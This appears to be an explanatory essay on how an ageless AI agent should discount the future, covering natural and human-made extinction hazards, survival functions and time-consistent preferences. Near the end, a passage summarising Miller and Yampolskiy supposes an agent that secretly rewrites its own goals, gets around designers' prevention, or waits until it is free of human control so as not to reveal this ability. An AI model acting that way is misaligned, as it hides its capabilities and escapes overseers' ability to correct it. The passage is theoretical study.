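We can learn little about pure time preference from these choices. They concern money, which people have many reasons to want early and a chatbot has no obvious use for at any date. The model may be answering as a typical person would, because it learned from text that people wrote. The shape of the curve doesn't identify its cause either, since an agent that values all times equally can still produce a hyperbola if its forecasts are noisy.

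A better experiment would use outcomes that the model might care about for their own sake. For example, the researcher could ask the model whether one village should get clean water this year or two similar villages should get it in ten years, with delivery certain in both cases. The researcher could then change what the model believes about its own retirement date. A model that cares about the villages should give the same answer regardless of the date, while one that cares about seeing the result should become less patient when it believes its retirement is close. The researcher would also need to reword the question and swap the order of the options, because an answer that changes with either would be weak evidence of a preference.

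### Cooperation in repeated games

Tyler took another reason to worry about agents that discount heavily from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Agents that meet repeatedly can safely cooperate because any agent that cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow. If they care too little about tomorrow, that loss no longer deters them from cheating.

In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

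Now let them play round after round, and let w be the weight that a player gives to each round relative to the one before. Suppose one player will cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. If the other always cooperates, they get

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

If they defect from the start, they get 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

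Cooperating with a more forgiving partner requires more patience. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − w²). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. A player with a weight of 0.6 would therefore cooperate with the unforgiving partner but exploit tit for tat.

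How much an agent can discount and still cooperate depends on how often the players meet. At 5% a year, w stays above 2/3 as long as the rounds are less than about 7.9 years apart. If an agent discounts only for a one-in-a-million yearly risk, the rounds can be about 400,000 years apart. The machine that discounts pats on the head by 10% a day would cooperate with tit for tat only if it played at least once every 3.8 days.

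These thresholds are the same whether w comes from pure time preference or from the chance that the game will end. An agent that does not age can therefore still be a poor partner for someone who does. If a human partner has a 5% chance of dying each year, the machine should give next year's round with that person a weight of at most 0.95, however long it expects to last itself. Patience does not guarantee cooperation, because if each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating, even when w is very close to 1.

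## Which external hazards remain, and how large they are

An agent that does not age and keeps several well-separated copies of itself still has to discount for common-mode hazards, which destroy every copy at once. Tyler gave the example of a collision with a large celestial body. If all the copies are on Earth, how likely is such a collision, and how does it compare with other dangers?

### How often asteroids hit the Earth

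Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the asteroids and comets that come near the Earth's orbit, puts the average time between impacts at about 20,000 years for bodies more than 140 metres across. For bodies more than a kilometre across, it is about 640,000 years, or a yearly chance of about one in 640,000.

The asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across. To estimate how often bodies that size hit Earth, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, simulated 42,721 large asteroids from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. A spinning asteroid gives off the Sun's heat unevenly, which slowly pushes it inwards or outwards, so they simulated three versions of each asteroid with different rates of drift, all for a billion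 years. They expect 16 to 32 impacts per billion years by bodies more than 5 kilometres across, and two to four by bodies more than 10 kilometres across.

These rates are uncertain. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, simulating the orbits of five million imaginary bodies more than about 140 metres across over 150 years. Three hit the Earth. Dividing three by 5,000,000 × 150 gives each body a yearly chance of four in a billion, and multiplying by the 22,800 such bodies they think exist gives about one impact every 11,000 years. That is almost twice the rate in *NEOMOD 3*, but a single extra hit or miss would have changed it by a third. The earlier estimates they collected range from one impact every 2,000 years to one every 100,000.

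Astronomers have found most of the large near-Earth asteroids but fewer than half of the medium-sized ones. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids larger than a kilometre, with about 50 still to find, and 11,373 larger than 140 metres, with about 14,000 still to find. NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, gave a similar figure for the second group, saying that the agency had located about 40% of some 25,000 asteroids (The Washington Times, February 2026). Both the counts and the estimates are rough, because astronomers usually infer an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that there are 830 asteroids larger than a kilometre, give or take 60, so its central figure is lower than the 874 that NASA already lists.

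| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| over 10 m | 40 years | under 1% |
| over 140 m | 20,000 years | 45% |
| over 1 km | 640,000 years | 95% |
| over 5 km | 31–63 million years | probably nearly all |
| over 10 km | 250–500 million years | two known, probably all |

(The figure for 10-metre bodies is the shakiest. Observations of fireballs suggest that they arrive about every ten years. The share found uses the total of 40,792 known near-Earth asteroids in ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026).)

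Only the largest asteroids could plausibly destroy an agent with copies on several continents. A 140-metre asteroid can devastate a region, but a much larger one also throws up enough dust to darken the sky worldwide, which could stop plants from growing. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite an estimate that impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. They think a one-kilometre asteroid probably would not wipe out humanity.

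### Why finding an asteroid changes the hazard

Finding an asteroid changes the probability an agent should assign to an impact. The background rate is an average over all the bodies that might be out there. Once astronomers know a body's orbit well enough, they can replace its share of that average with a prediction, which is nearly always that it will miss Earth.

*The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) finds that no known kilometre-sized asteroid threatens to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so the hazard over that period comes only from undiscovered ones. If the 50 still undiscovered are as likely to hit as the others, they account for 50/924 of the background rate, or about one chance in 12 million a year. The search has reduced this part of the agent's hazard rate more than eighteenfold.

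Some evidence suggests that the remaining 50 are not unusually dangerous. Nugent and colleagues point out that a 1958 estimate of the impact rate is close to recent ones, although astronomers have found many more asteroids since then. If early surveys had missed a large group of bodies on unusual orbits, later discoveries should have changed the estimate. Objects from outside the Solar System, such as 'Oumuamua, discovered in 2017, are a possible exception.

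Predictions of asteroid impacts become less reliable the further ahead they look. For an asteroid to hit the Earth, its orbit must pass almost exactly through the Earth's orbit, and both bodies must reach that point at the same time. Astronomers can often work out how close the two orbits will come for many centuries ahead. The asteroid's position along its orbit is harder to predict, because each close pass by a planet magnifies any error. After a few centuries, the asteroid could be almost anywhere on its orbit.

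Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues calculated the orbits of the known kilometre-sized asteroids for the next thousand years, using 21 slightly different starting points for each. They rank 1994 PC1 as the most hazardous. For almost the whole period, the gap between its orbit and the Earth's will be smaller than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Its position is predictable until 2525, when it will pass the Earth at a distance that nobody can yet calculate precisely. Averaged over the thousand years, its chance of coming closer than the Moon is about one in 6,600 per year. Its chance of hitting the Earth is much lower, since the Moon's distance is about 60 times the Earth's radius.

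Impacts by most of the asteroids can be ruled out for the full thousand years, because their orbits stay more than 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth's. This is only limited reassurance, because the background rate already allows for only about 40 of the asteroids being on closer orbits at any one time. Once the positions of those 40 or so become unpredictable, the estimated hazard should rise back towards one in 640,000 a year.

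Over much longer periods, the population of near-Earth asteroids changes, because each one eventually hits a planet, breaks up near the Sun or leaves the Solar System. Nesvorný and colleagues calculate that a new kilometre-sized body has to arrive about every 4,000 years to keep the number steady, so even a complete list made today will slowly go out of date.

An agent today should not assume a lower impact rate for the 2500s just because astronomers in 2500 will presumably have ruled out most impacts before 2600. Those astronomers might instead find an asteroid that is going to hit. Finding it would reduce the chance of an impact only if someone then deflected it.

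### How an estimated risk rises and falls

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how much an estimate of impact risk can change even though the asteroid's path stays the same. It was discovered with a telescope in Chile on December 27, 2024. Astronomers first gave it a little over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032, and by February 2025 this had risen to 3.1%, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*. After observations on the night of February 19–20, the estimate fell to 0.28%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and NASA later lowered it to 0.004%.

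The estimated chance of an asteroid impact normally rises before it collapses. Suppose the first observations leave 100 equally likely places where an asteroid could be on a certain day, and the Earth will be in one of them. The chance of an impact is 1%. Better observations then rule out 68 of the other places, leaving 32, including the Earth's, and the chance rises to 3.1%. If the next observations rule out the Earth's place, the chance drops to zero. Most asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact will miss, but about one in 32 will hit.

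The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 also rose at first, from 1% to 4.3%. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out an impact. It now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface.

Even when its estimated chance of impact was 3.1%, this asteroid gave an agent with copies in many places almost no reason to discount the future. It is about 53 to 67 metres across, which is large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten a civilisation. An agent whose only copy was in a city that might be hit would have had reason to worry, but it could easily have stored another copy elsewhere.

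### Comets that arrive without much warning

Searching is much less useful against long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and are too far away to see for almost all of that time. *How much earlier would LSST have discovered currently known long-period comets?* (2024) reports that astronomers discovered 92% of the known ones no more than four years before their closest approach to the Sun, and about 85% within a year before or after it.

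The Oort cloud, the distant region that these comets come from, may also contain rocky bodies. They would give even less warning, because they would not brighten as an icy comet does when it warms up. *Eight billion asteroids in the Oort cloud* (2014) raises the possibility that one might hit Earth undetected.

Astronomers could detect approaching comets earlier by searching along the orbits of meteor showers, which come from debris that comets leave behind. *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets* (2024) estimates that this would add about a year of warning for the smallest comets it considers and over 12 years for the largest.

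Large comets rarely hit the Earth. *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* estimates that comets at least two kilometres across do so about once every 150 million years on average. The hazard from these comets is less than a tenth of that from undiscovered kilometre-sized asteroids. But astronomers can keep reducing the asteroid hazard by finding the 50 that remain, while most of the comets are out of sight.

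### What would kill people and what would destroy machines

Estimates of natural hazards mostly cover the risk to people or to life in general. For an agent that runs on computers, the relevant risk is that an event destroys its copies or permanently cuts off their power and maintenance. Dust from a large impact would ruin harvests, but computers don't need food, so one in an undamaged bunker could survive if its power stayed on and its disks were replaced. As long as people do that work, an event that killed everyone would probably stop the machines within a few years. A machine that could run its own power stations and factories might continue after humans were gone.

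The largest volcanic eruptions also threaten people mainly by cooling the climate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of how often eruptions eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, once every 17,000 years and once every 1.1 million years, so the rate is very uncertain. People survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, happen only about once every 20 to 30 million years. Machines near a large eruption would be no safer than people. Further away, falling ash could clog cooling systems and short-circuit power lines, but an eruption seems unlikely to destroy stored copies on every continent.

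Extreme solar storms endanger machines much more than people. The atmosphere protects people on the ground, but a storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long power lines, and these currents can damage large transformers. In March 1989 a storm blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec for about nine hours. The storm of 1859, the Carrington event, was stronger and disrupted telegraph systems in Europe and North America. One storm of that strength in about 170 years suggests a yearly chance of roughly half a percent, though a single event is very weak evidence. Even so, such storms are probably thousands of times more frequent than impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids.

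A long blackout would not usually kill the agent. Disks and chips are too small to pick up much current from the changing field, so most stored copies should survive even if it takes years to replace the transformers. The go player would miss the games he could have played during the blackout, then resume playing. If his discount function is the chance that he is active at a given time, it would dip and then recover. He would die only if the power never came back or his disks decayed first.

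Exploding stars are dangerous mainly because their radiation could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a dangerous supernova about every 100 million years and a dangerous gamma-ray burst, a brief, intense flash of radiation, about every 170 million years. The atmosphere would shield machines on the ground from most of the direct radiation. A copy on the Moon's surface would be safe from an impact on Earth but more exposed to this radiation, because it would have no atmosphere to shield it.

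They also list one hazard that would destroy both machines and people. Physicists have not ruled out that empty space could collapse into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including copies on other planets. They cite an estimated rate of less than one such event every billion years.

### The limit that human survival sets

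Adding up known hazards leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how high the total natural risk could be, given how long people have already survived. If natural causes have a constant rate μ of wiping us out, the chance of lasting t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. To find the rate that would have made this a one-in-a-million piece of luck, we can solve

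exp(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶

This gives μ = 0.000069, or about one chance in 14,000 a year. A higher rate would make our survival even more surprising, so the true rate is almost certainly below this.

A less cautious version uses the annual extinction rate that would have given us a one in ten chance of lasting this long, which is about one in 87,000. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the rate is one in 870,000.

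These figures are upper limits, and the actual rate could be far lower. Our survival so far would be unsurprising at a rate of one in a billion a year. The fossil record also fits a low rate, with 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Only survivors can calculate these limits, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the resulting bias is probably small.

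The calculation assumes that natural risks are no higher now than they were for our ancestors. That is reasonable for people but not for machines. Our ancestors survived every solar storm of the past 200,000 years, but we cannot infer from their survival what the same storms would do to a power grid.

### The rates side by side

The 2006 Stern Review, written for the British government, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which implies about a 9.5% chance within a century. That annual rate is over 14 times the most cautious upper limit on the rate of natural extinction. If it is realistic, at least 93% of the risk must come from hazards that people create.

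The next table shows how much weight future utility would have at each rate if the event always ended the agent.

| Rate or hazard | Yearly chance | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% discount rate | 1 in 20 | 0.0059 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | practically 0 |
| Stern Review | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Natural extinction, most cautious limit | 1 in 14,000 | 0.993 | 0.93 | 10⁻³⁰ |
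| Eruption over 1,000 km³, higher estimate | 1 in 17,000 | 0.994 | 0.94 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Natural extinction, less cautious limit | 1 in 87,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |
| Asteroid over 1 km, background rate | 1 in 640,000 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.21 |
| Natural extinction, limit from the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.32 |
| Flood basalt | 1 in 32 million | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.97 |
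| Asteroid over 5 km | 1 in 42 million | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| Nearby supernova | 1 in 100 million | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Long-period comet over 2 km | 1 in 150 million | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.993 |
| Gamma-ray burst | 1 in 170 million | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.994 |

One-kilometre asteroids and 1,000-cubic-kilometre eruptions give less reason to discount than their rows suggest, because neither would be likely to destroy every copy. The hazards in the last five rows are more likely to do so, and their combined probability is about one in 13 million a year. If the go player faced only these hazards, and each was certain to kill him, he would study for about 29 years and value a win a million years from now at more than nine-tenths of a win today.

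Tyler was right that hazards from celestial bodies give an ageless agent very little reason to discount the future. Over a century or a millennium, their effect is too small to matter for almost any decision.

### Hazards that people create

Natural hazards may account for only a small part of the total extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If such a war had a one in a thousand chance of wiping out humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on the risk from all natural causes combined.

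Both numbers in this example are uncertain, because Kennedy was guessing and nobody knows how likely a nuclear war would be to cause extinction. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, so their survival over that period rules out only very high rates of extinction from nuclear war. They have even less experience with engineered diseases or advanced artificial intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risks people create are probably larger than the natural ones, but they admit that this relies much more on speculation.

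People can also make a natural hazard worse. Air travel could spread a new disease that would once have stayed in one region, and a government could mistake a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack.

Human extinction is hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all people, in every environment where they live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. An agent that depends on computers could be much easier to eliminate. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories and power grids might leave billions of people alive but no one able to run the agent again. A computer virus could erase its copies without hurting anyone, or its operator could retire it.

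This makes the total hazard for such an agent very uncertain. If human-made hazards total one in 1,000 a year, removing the five natural hazards at the bottom of the table would lower the agent's discount rate by less than one part in 10,000. If human-made hazards total one in a billion a year, those five natural hazards would account for almost all of the discount rate.

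## How the discount rate should follow a changing hazard

Tyler expected the danger from celestial bodies to last only "for a while", and thought that a machine's discounting should change as the danger did. To work out how, we need the survival function for a hazard rate that varies. Adding up the hazard from now until time t gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral is the total hazard up to time t. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for ten years and 0.2% a year for the next fifty. The total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the agent's chance of lasting all sixty years is exp(−0.2), or 82%. If the fifty safer years came first, the chance of lasting sixty years would be the same, but the chance of lasting fifty would be 90% instead of 84%.

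The agent's discount rate for a given year depends only on that year's danger, but the weight it gives to that year depends on all the danger before it.

### A hazard that rises before it falls

Suppose astronomers have found almost every large body that could hit the Earth in the next hundred years, which leaves a hazard of 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in a hundred million. They can't predict impacts after that, so the hazard returns to a background rate of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. From year 10,000 the agent spreads to other planets and eventually other stars, and its hazard falls with the square of time:

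h(t) = 100/t²

At year 10,000 this formula gives 10⁻⁶, so the curve has no jump there. These are round numbers for illustration. The background rate is close to the estimates for impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids, the first figure assumes a better survey than today's, and the final fall is a guess about how much spreading out might reduce the hazard.

| Period | Hazard per year | Total hazard in the period | Chance of surviving to its end |
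|---|---|---|---|
| Now to year 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |
| Year 100 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0099 | 99.0% |
| Year 10,000 to 100,000 | falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.009 | 98.1% |
| Year 100,000 to 1 million | falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009 | 98.04% |
| All later time | falls towards zero | 0.0001 | 98.03% |

The agent has about a 99% chance of reaching year 10,000 and a 98% chance of lasting forever. It faces about as much danger in all the time after year 10,000 as in the 9,900 years before it.

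The discount rate rises a hundredfold when the survey's predictions end, then stays level and finally falls. People in experiments usually discount most steeply over the shortest delays, but this agent should discount less over the next century than over any century in the following ten thousand years.

No constant rate can replace this curve. An agent that always used the present rate of 10⁻⁸ would weight year 10,000 at 0.9999, which is slightly too high, and year one billion at 0.00005, which is far too low. If it always used the background rate of 10⁻⁶, it would weight year one million at only 0.37.

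### When the weight of the far future never reaches zero

An agent with enough copies has a chance of lasting for ever, and the rule behind that result applies to any changing hazard. If the total hazard over all future time is a finite number H, the survival function never falls below exp(−H). If the total is infinite, the survival function falls to zero, though possibly very slowly.

If the hazard falls in proportion to t^(−α), the total hazard is finite when α is greater than 1. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that an agent facing such a hazard has a chance of lasting forever even if it never copies itself. The agent in the table has this chance because its α is eventually 2.

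If the agent's hazard fell only in proportion to 1/t after year 10,000, its total hazard would be infinite and the weight of the future would approach zero. But the weight would still be 0.95 after a million years and 0.88 after a billion, and would not fall to a half for about 5 × 10³³ years. A finite total hazard gives an agent some chance of lasting for ever, but if the total is 20, that chance is only two in a billion.

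So for most decisions, how much hazard builds up before the dates the agent can affect matters more than whether the weight ever reaches zero. Some danger may also remain wherever the agent goes, such as the possible collapse of empty space. If that happened once per billion years on average, the agent's chance of surviving it would be about 99% over ten million years and about 37% over a billion.

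### A danger with a known date

Sometimes an agent knows when a danger will come. Suppose that an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting the go player's town in year 40, that the impact would kill him, and that he faces no other danger. His discount function is 1 until the day of the possible impact and 0.97 afterwards, so his discount rate is zero on every other day.

An admirer offers him a prize of 98 units in year 39 or 100 units in year 41. The later prize is worth 97 to him now, so he should take the earlier one. If the choice were between years 10 and 12, he should take the 100 units, because he will certainly be alive for both. He should also take the 100 units if the choice were between years 50 and 52, since the asteroid reduces the value of both prizes by 3%. The danger affects the comparison only when one prize comes before the impact and the other comes after it.

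The correct weight for year 1,000 is still 0.97. If a designer spread the 3% over 40 years as an annual rate of about 0.076%, and the player went on discounting at that rate, he would give year 1,000 a weight of 0.47.

New observations change the weight of everything after year 40. If they rule out an impact, the weight returns to 1. If they show that the asteroid will hit, the weight falls to 0, and the player should move whatever he can to an earlier date. Today's weight of 0.97 is the average of these two weights, with a 97% chance of the first and a 3% chance of the second.

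He can also gain by waiting for the news. Suppose astronomers will settle the matter in year 30 and he can choose his prize then. He will take the 100 units if the asteroid is going to miss and the 98 units if it is going to hit. This plan is worth

0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 98 = 99.94

units, nearly two more than choosing today. But if no news arrives, he has no reason to become more worried as the date approaches. In year 39 the danger is still 3%, just as it was at the start.

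### Which discount rates cause changes of mind

Yudkowsky's warning about discount curves that are not exponential goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz explains that the weight he gives to drinking champagne next September 26 could depend on how far away that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. The weight will probably rise as the day approaches if distance matters, but will stay the same if only the date matters.

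Strotz's result concerns weights that depend on distance, where λ(n) is the weight of a year n years away. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 gives the later year λ(2)/λ(1) times the weight of the earlier one. In 1957, the ratio becomes λ(1)/λ(0). They are sure to keep to their plan, whatever choices they face, only if the two ratios are equal. The same must hold for every other pair of neighbouring years, so each year of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor k. λ(n) is therefore the exponential curve kⁿ.

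*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example of an agent whose discounting makes it abandon a plan even though it has learned nothing new. The agent gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), and can have 16 units on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

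A hazard that depends on the date doesn't have this effect. An agent that has survived to year k divides its survival probabilities for all later dates by S(k), so the ratio between the weights of any two of those dates, S(t₂)/S(t₁), does not change. For example, an agent that faces the hazards in the table and reaches year 10,000 raises its estimated chance of lasting for ever from 98% to 99%, and raises the weight of every later date by the same proportion.

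Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let an agent use a different set of weights at each age. They prove that its plans are safe from reversal in every possible environment if and only if each later set is a rescaled copy of the original set for the dates that remain. Rescaling can't change a choice, because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, but any other change in the weights can. Suppose an agent now gives year 20 nine-tenths of the weight of year 10, but will later give it eight-tenths. If it can have either 0.85 units in year 10 or 1 unit in year 20, it will plan to wait, since 0.9 is more than 0.85, and then change its mind, since 0.8 is less.

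Strotz's result is the special case in which the weights must also be the same function of delay at every age. Without that restriction, many other curves are consistent. One gives year t a weight proportional to 1/t², as an agent would if its hazard rate were 2/t. At age 10, this agent gives year 20 a quarter of the weight of the present, and at age 1,000 it gives year 2,000 a quarter. It looks further ahead as it gets older but never goes back on a plan. This is a natural model for the "possibly immortal agent" of Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper.

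The theorem also distinguishes between planning a fixed number of rounds ahead and planning until a fixed date. Suppose an agent can end a game whenever it likes, for a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. If it cares only about the current round and the next one, it will always prefer to wait one more round, so it will never end the game and will get nothing. If it knows that it will be shut down after the tenth round, it will end the game in that round and collect 10/11. A machine that always looks a thousand years ahead could likewise postpone a task forever, while a machine that plans until the year 3000 could not.

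Small errors are much less serious. Lattimore and Hutter show that if an agent's weights are slightly inconsistent, it loses only a little by changing its plans. A machine can therefore, without much risk, round its survival probabilities or ignore dates whose combined weight is tiny.

### Why falling risk can look like impatience

In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) extends Strotz's result to people who don't know how long they will live. He shows that they will keep to their plans if and only if their rate of pure time preference is constant, and possibly zero. This holds for any pattern of mortality, provided they maximize expected utility and update their beliefs correctly as they survive. So Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to a discount rate that falls because the world is getting safer.

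Halevy also shows that a consistent person will be less impatient about later delays exactly when their hazard rate is falling. He applies this to promises as well as death. Suppose a fifth of people who promise money never pay, and the rest always do. Someone who values a dollar equally at any date should prefer $100 in hand to a promise of $110 in a year, which is worth $88 on average. But they should prefer a promise of $110 in eleven years to a promise of $100 in ten, because the same risk applies to both. If the $100 appears in year ten, they will know the promise was good and will still choose to wait another year for the $110.

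In a survey, this person would give the same answers as someone who always plans to wait in the future but never wants to wait now. The two differ only in what they do when year ten arrives. Halevy notes that every experiment he knew of had asked all its questions at one time, so none had directly observed people changing their minds.

Preferences are *stationary* if postponing two rewards by the same amount never changes which one a person prefers today. They are *time-invariant* if postponing the decision along with the rewards makes no difference. Millner and Heal (2018) explain that these properties are distinct from time consistency, but that any two of the three imply the third. An agent with a changing hazard keeps time consistency and loses very little by giving up the other two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity,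 since a person can reasonably want wine on one particular day.

Suppose someone offers the agent in the table a million units in year 50, or half a unit more in year 51. The added risk of waiting lowers the prize's expected value by 0.01 units, which is less than the half-unit gain, so the agent should wait. If the same offer applies to years 5,050 and 5,051, the added risk lowers the expected value by about one unit, so the agent should plan to take the earlier prize. It will still want to do so when year 5,050 arrives, unless it has learned something new.

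The agent will probably have learned something by then, because astronomers may have surveyed the following century for impacts. If they have ruled out almost all of them, the agent should wait for the extra half-unit. This change of mind is consistent with its best plan today, which already includes waiting if the survey finds nothing dangerous.

A designer could mistakenly program the table into a machine as a function of delay, so that the safe first century always starts now. In year 5,050 the machine would treat the coming year as safe, even if nobody had looked at the sky for millennia. It would depart from its plan without any evidence that the danger had fallen.

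### Agents whose preferences do shift

Some agents come into conflict with their later selves. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that applies a single discount rate to the whole future, but changes that rate as time passes. The agent can choose 100 units at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start it multiplies a reward's value by 0.95 for each step of delay, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. One step later it multiplies by only 0.75, so the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it prefers the 100.

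This could not happen if the agent had foreseen the danger behind the factor of 0.75. It would have applied that factor to the step between the two rewards from the beginning, and would have planned to take the 100. The problem arises because the agent applies its present rate to every future date. A designer builds such an agent by setting a machine's discount rate equal to today's hazard and updating it whenever the hazard changes.

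Strotz describes two ways for such an agent to cope. It can bind its future self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or it can choose the best plan that its future self will follow. Gan and other researchers treat the second approach as a game in which every time step has its own player. An *equilibrium* is a plan in which each player does the best it can by its own weights, given what the later players will do.

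In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent today gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards today, tomorrow and the day after. Tomorrow it will give weights of 3 and 1 to the last two days. It can take 4 units of reward now and nothing later, which is worth 8 by today's weights. Or it can take 1 unit now and choose tomorrow between 3 units that day and 1 unit that day plus 3 the next. By today's weights, this second plan is worth 9 if the agent waits for the later 3 units and 5 if it doesn't. But by tomorrow's weights, taking 3 units immediately is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6, so the agent won't wait.

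An agent that doesn't foresee this will aim for 9 and get 5, while one that does will take the 4 units now and get 8. If it could force tomorrow's self to wait, it would get 9, so by today's standards it should sacrifice up to one unit for that ability.

An agent can find it extremely difficult to predict its own future choices. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists, but there may be several, with different rewards. Gan and colleagues show that even determining whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent with a constant discount rate can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly.

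These costs give an agent a reason to rewrite its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy show how the agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) could do it. On Monday it changes its weights to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 units are worth 8 and the 30 units on Wednesday are worth 10. It waits, as Monday's self wanted. The change works because t + m is the distance from a fixed Monday. Weights that used to depend on delay now depend on the date, so they pass Lattimore and Hutter's test.

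The rewriting makes Monday's priorities permanent, though Tuesday's self might have preferred to make its own permanent instead. The agent still does not value all times equally. It may therefore welcome the change even though it would refuse to have its impatience removed, just as the go player whose designers gave him a 5% rate would.

Miller and Yampolskiy list reasons why an agent might not rewrite itself. Its designers may have prevented it, or it may find another way to control its future self, even by making that self less intelligent. It may also wait until it is no longer under human control, to avoid revealing that it can change its goals. If two copies of an agent each discount by their own elapsed time, they may disagree when they meet again, because time passes more slowly for a copy that travels near the speed of light.

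An agent that discounts only because of a known hazard does not need any of this, since it already wants its future self to do what that self will want to do.

### Does the risk of catastrophe fall towards zero?

The weight of the very distant future depends on whether the total risk of catastrophe is finite, and people disagree about that. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six this century. He thinks the present danger is unusually high and that if humanity survives the next few centuries, it could greatly reduce the danger.

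Suppose the risk is one in six this century and then halves every century. The chance of surviving for ever is

(5/6)^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = (5/6)² ≈ 69%

This total is finite even though the risk never reaches zero. If the risk instead stayed at one in six per century, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be 16%.

Critics of this hopeful view argue that the risk will settle at some level above zero. Old threats remain, since nobody can make people forget how to build nuclear weapons, and new ones keep appearing. Several of the worst are less than a century old. Dangerous technology also becomes cheaper, so more people can misuse it. For example, a hundred laboratories working with deadly viruses may be too great a risk even if ten are acceptable.

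If the risk after this century were one in 10,000 a year forever, humanity would last about another 8,400 years on average, which is short compared with the age of our species. The weight of the future would fall by about two-thirds every 10,000 years, so the distant future would matter very little.

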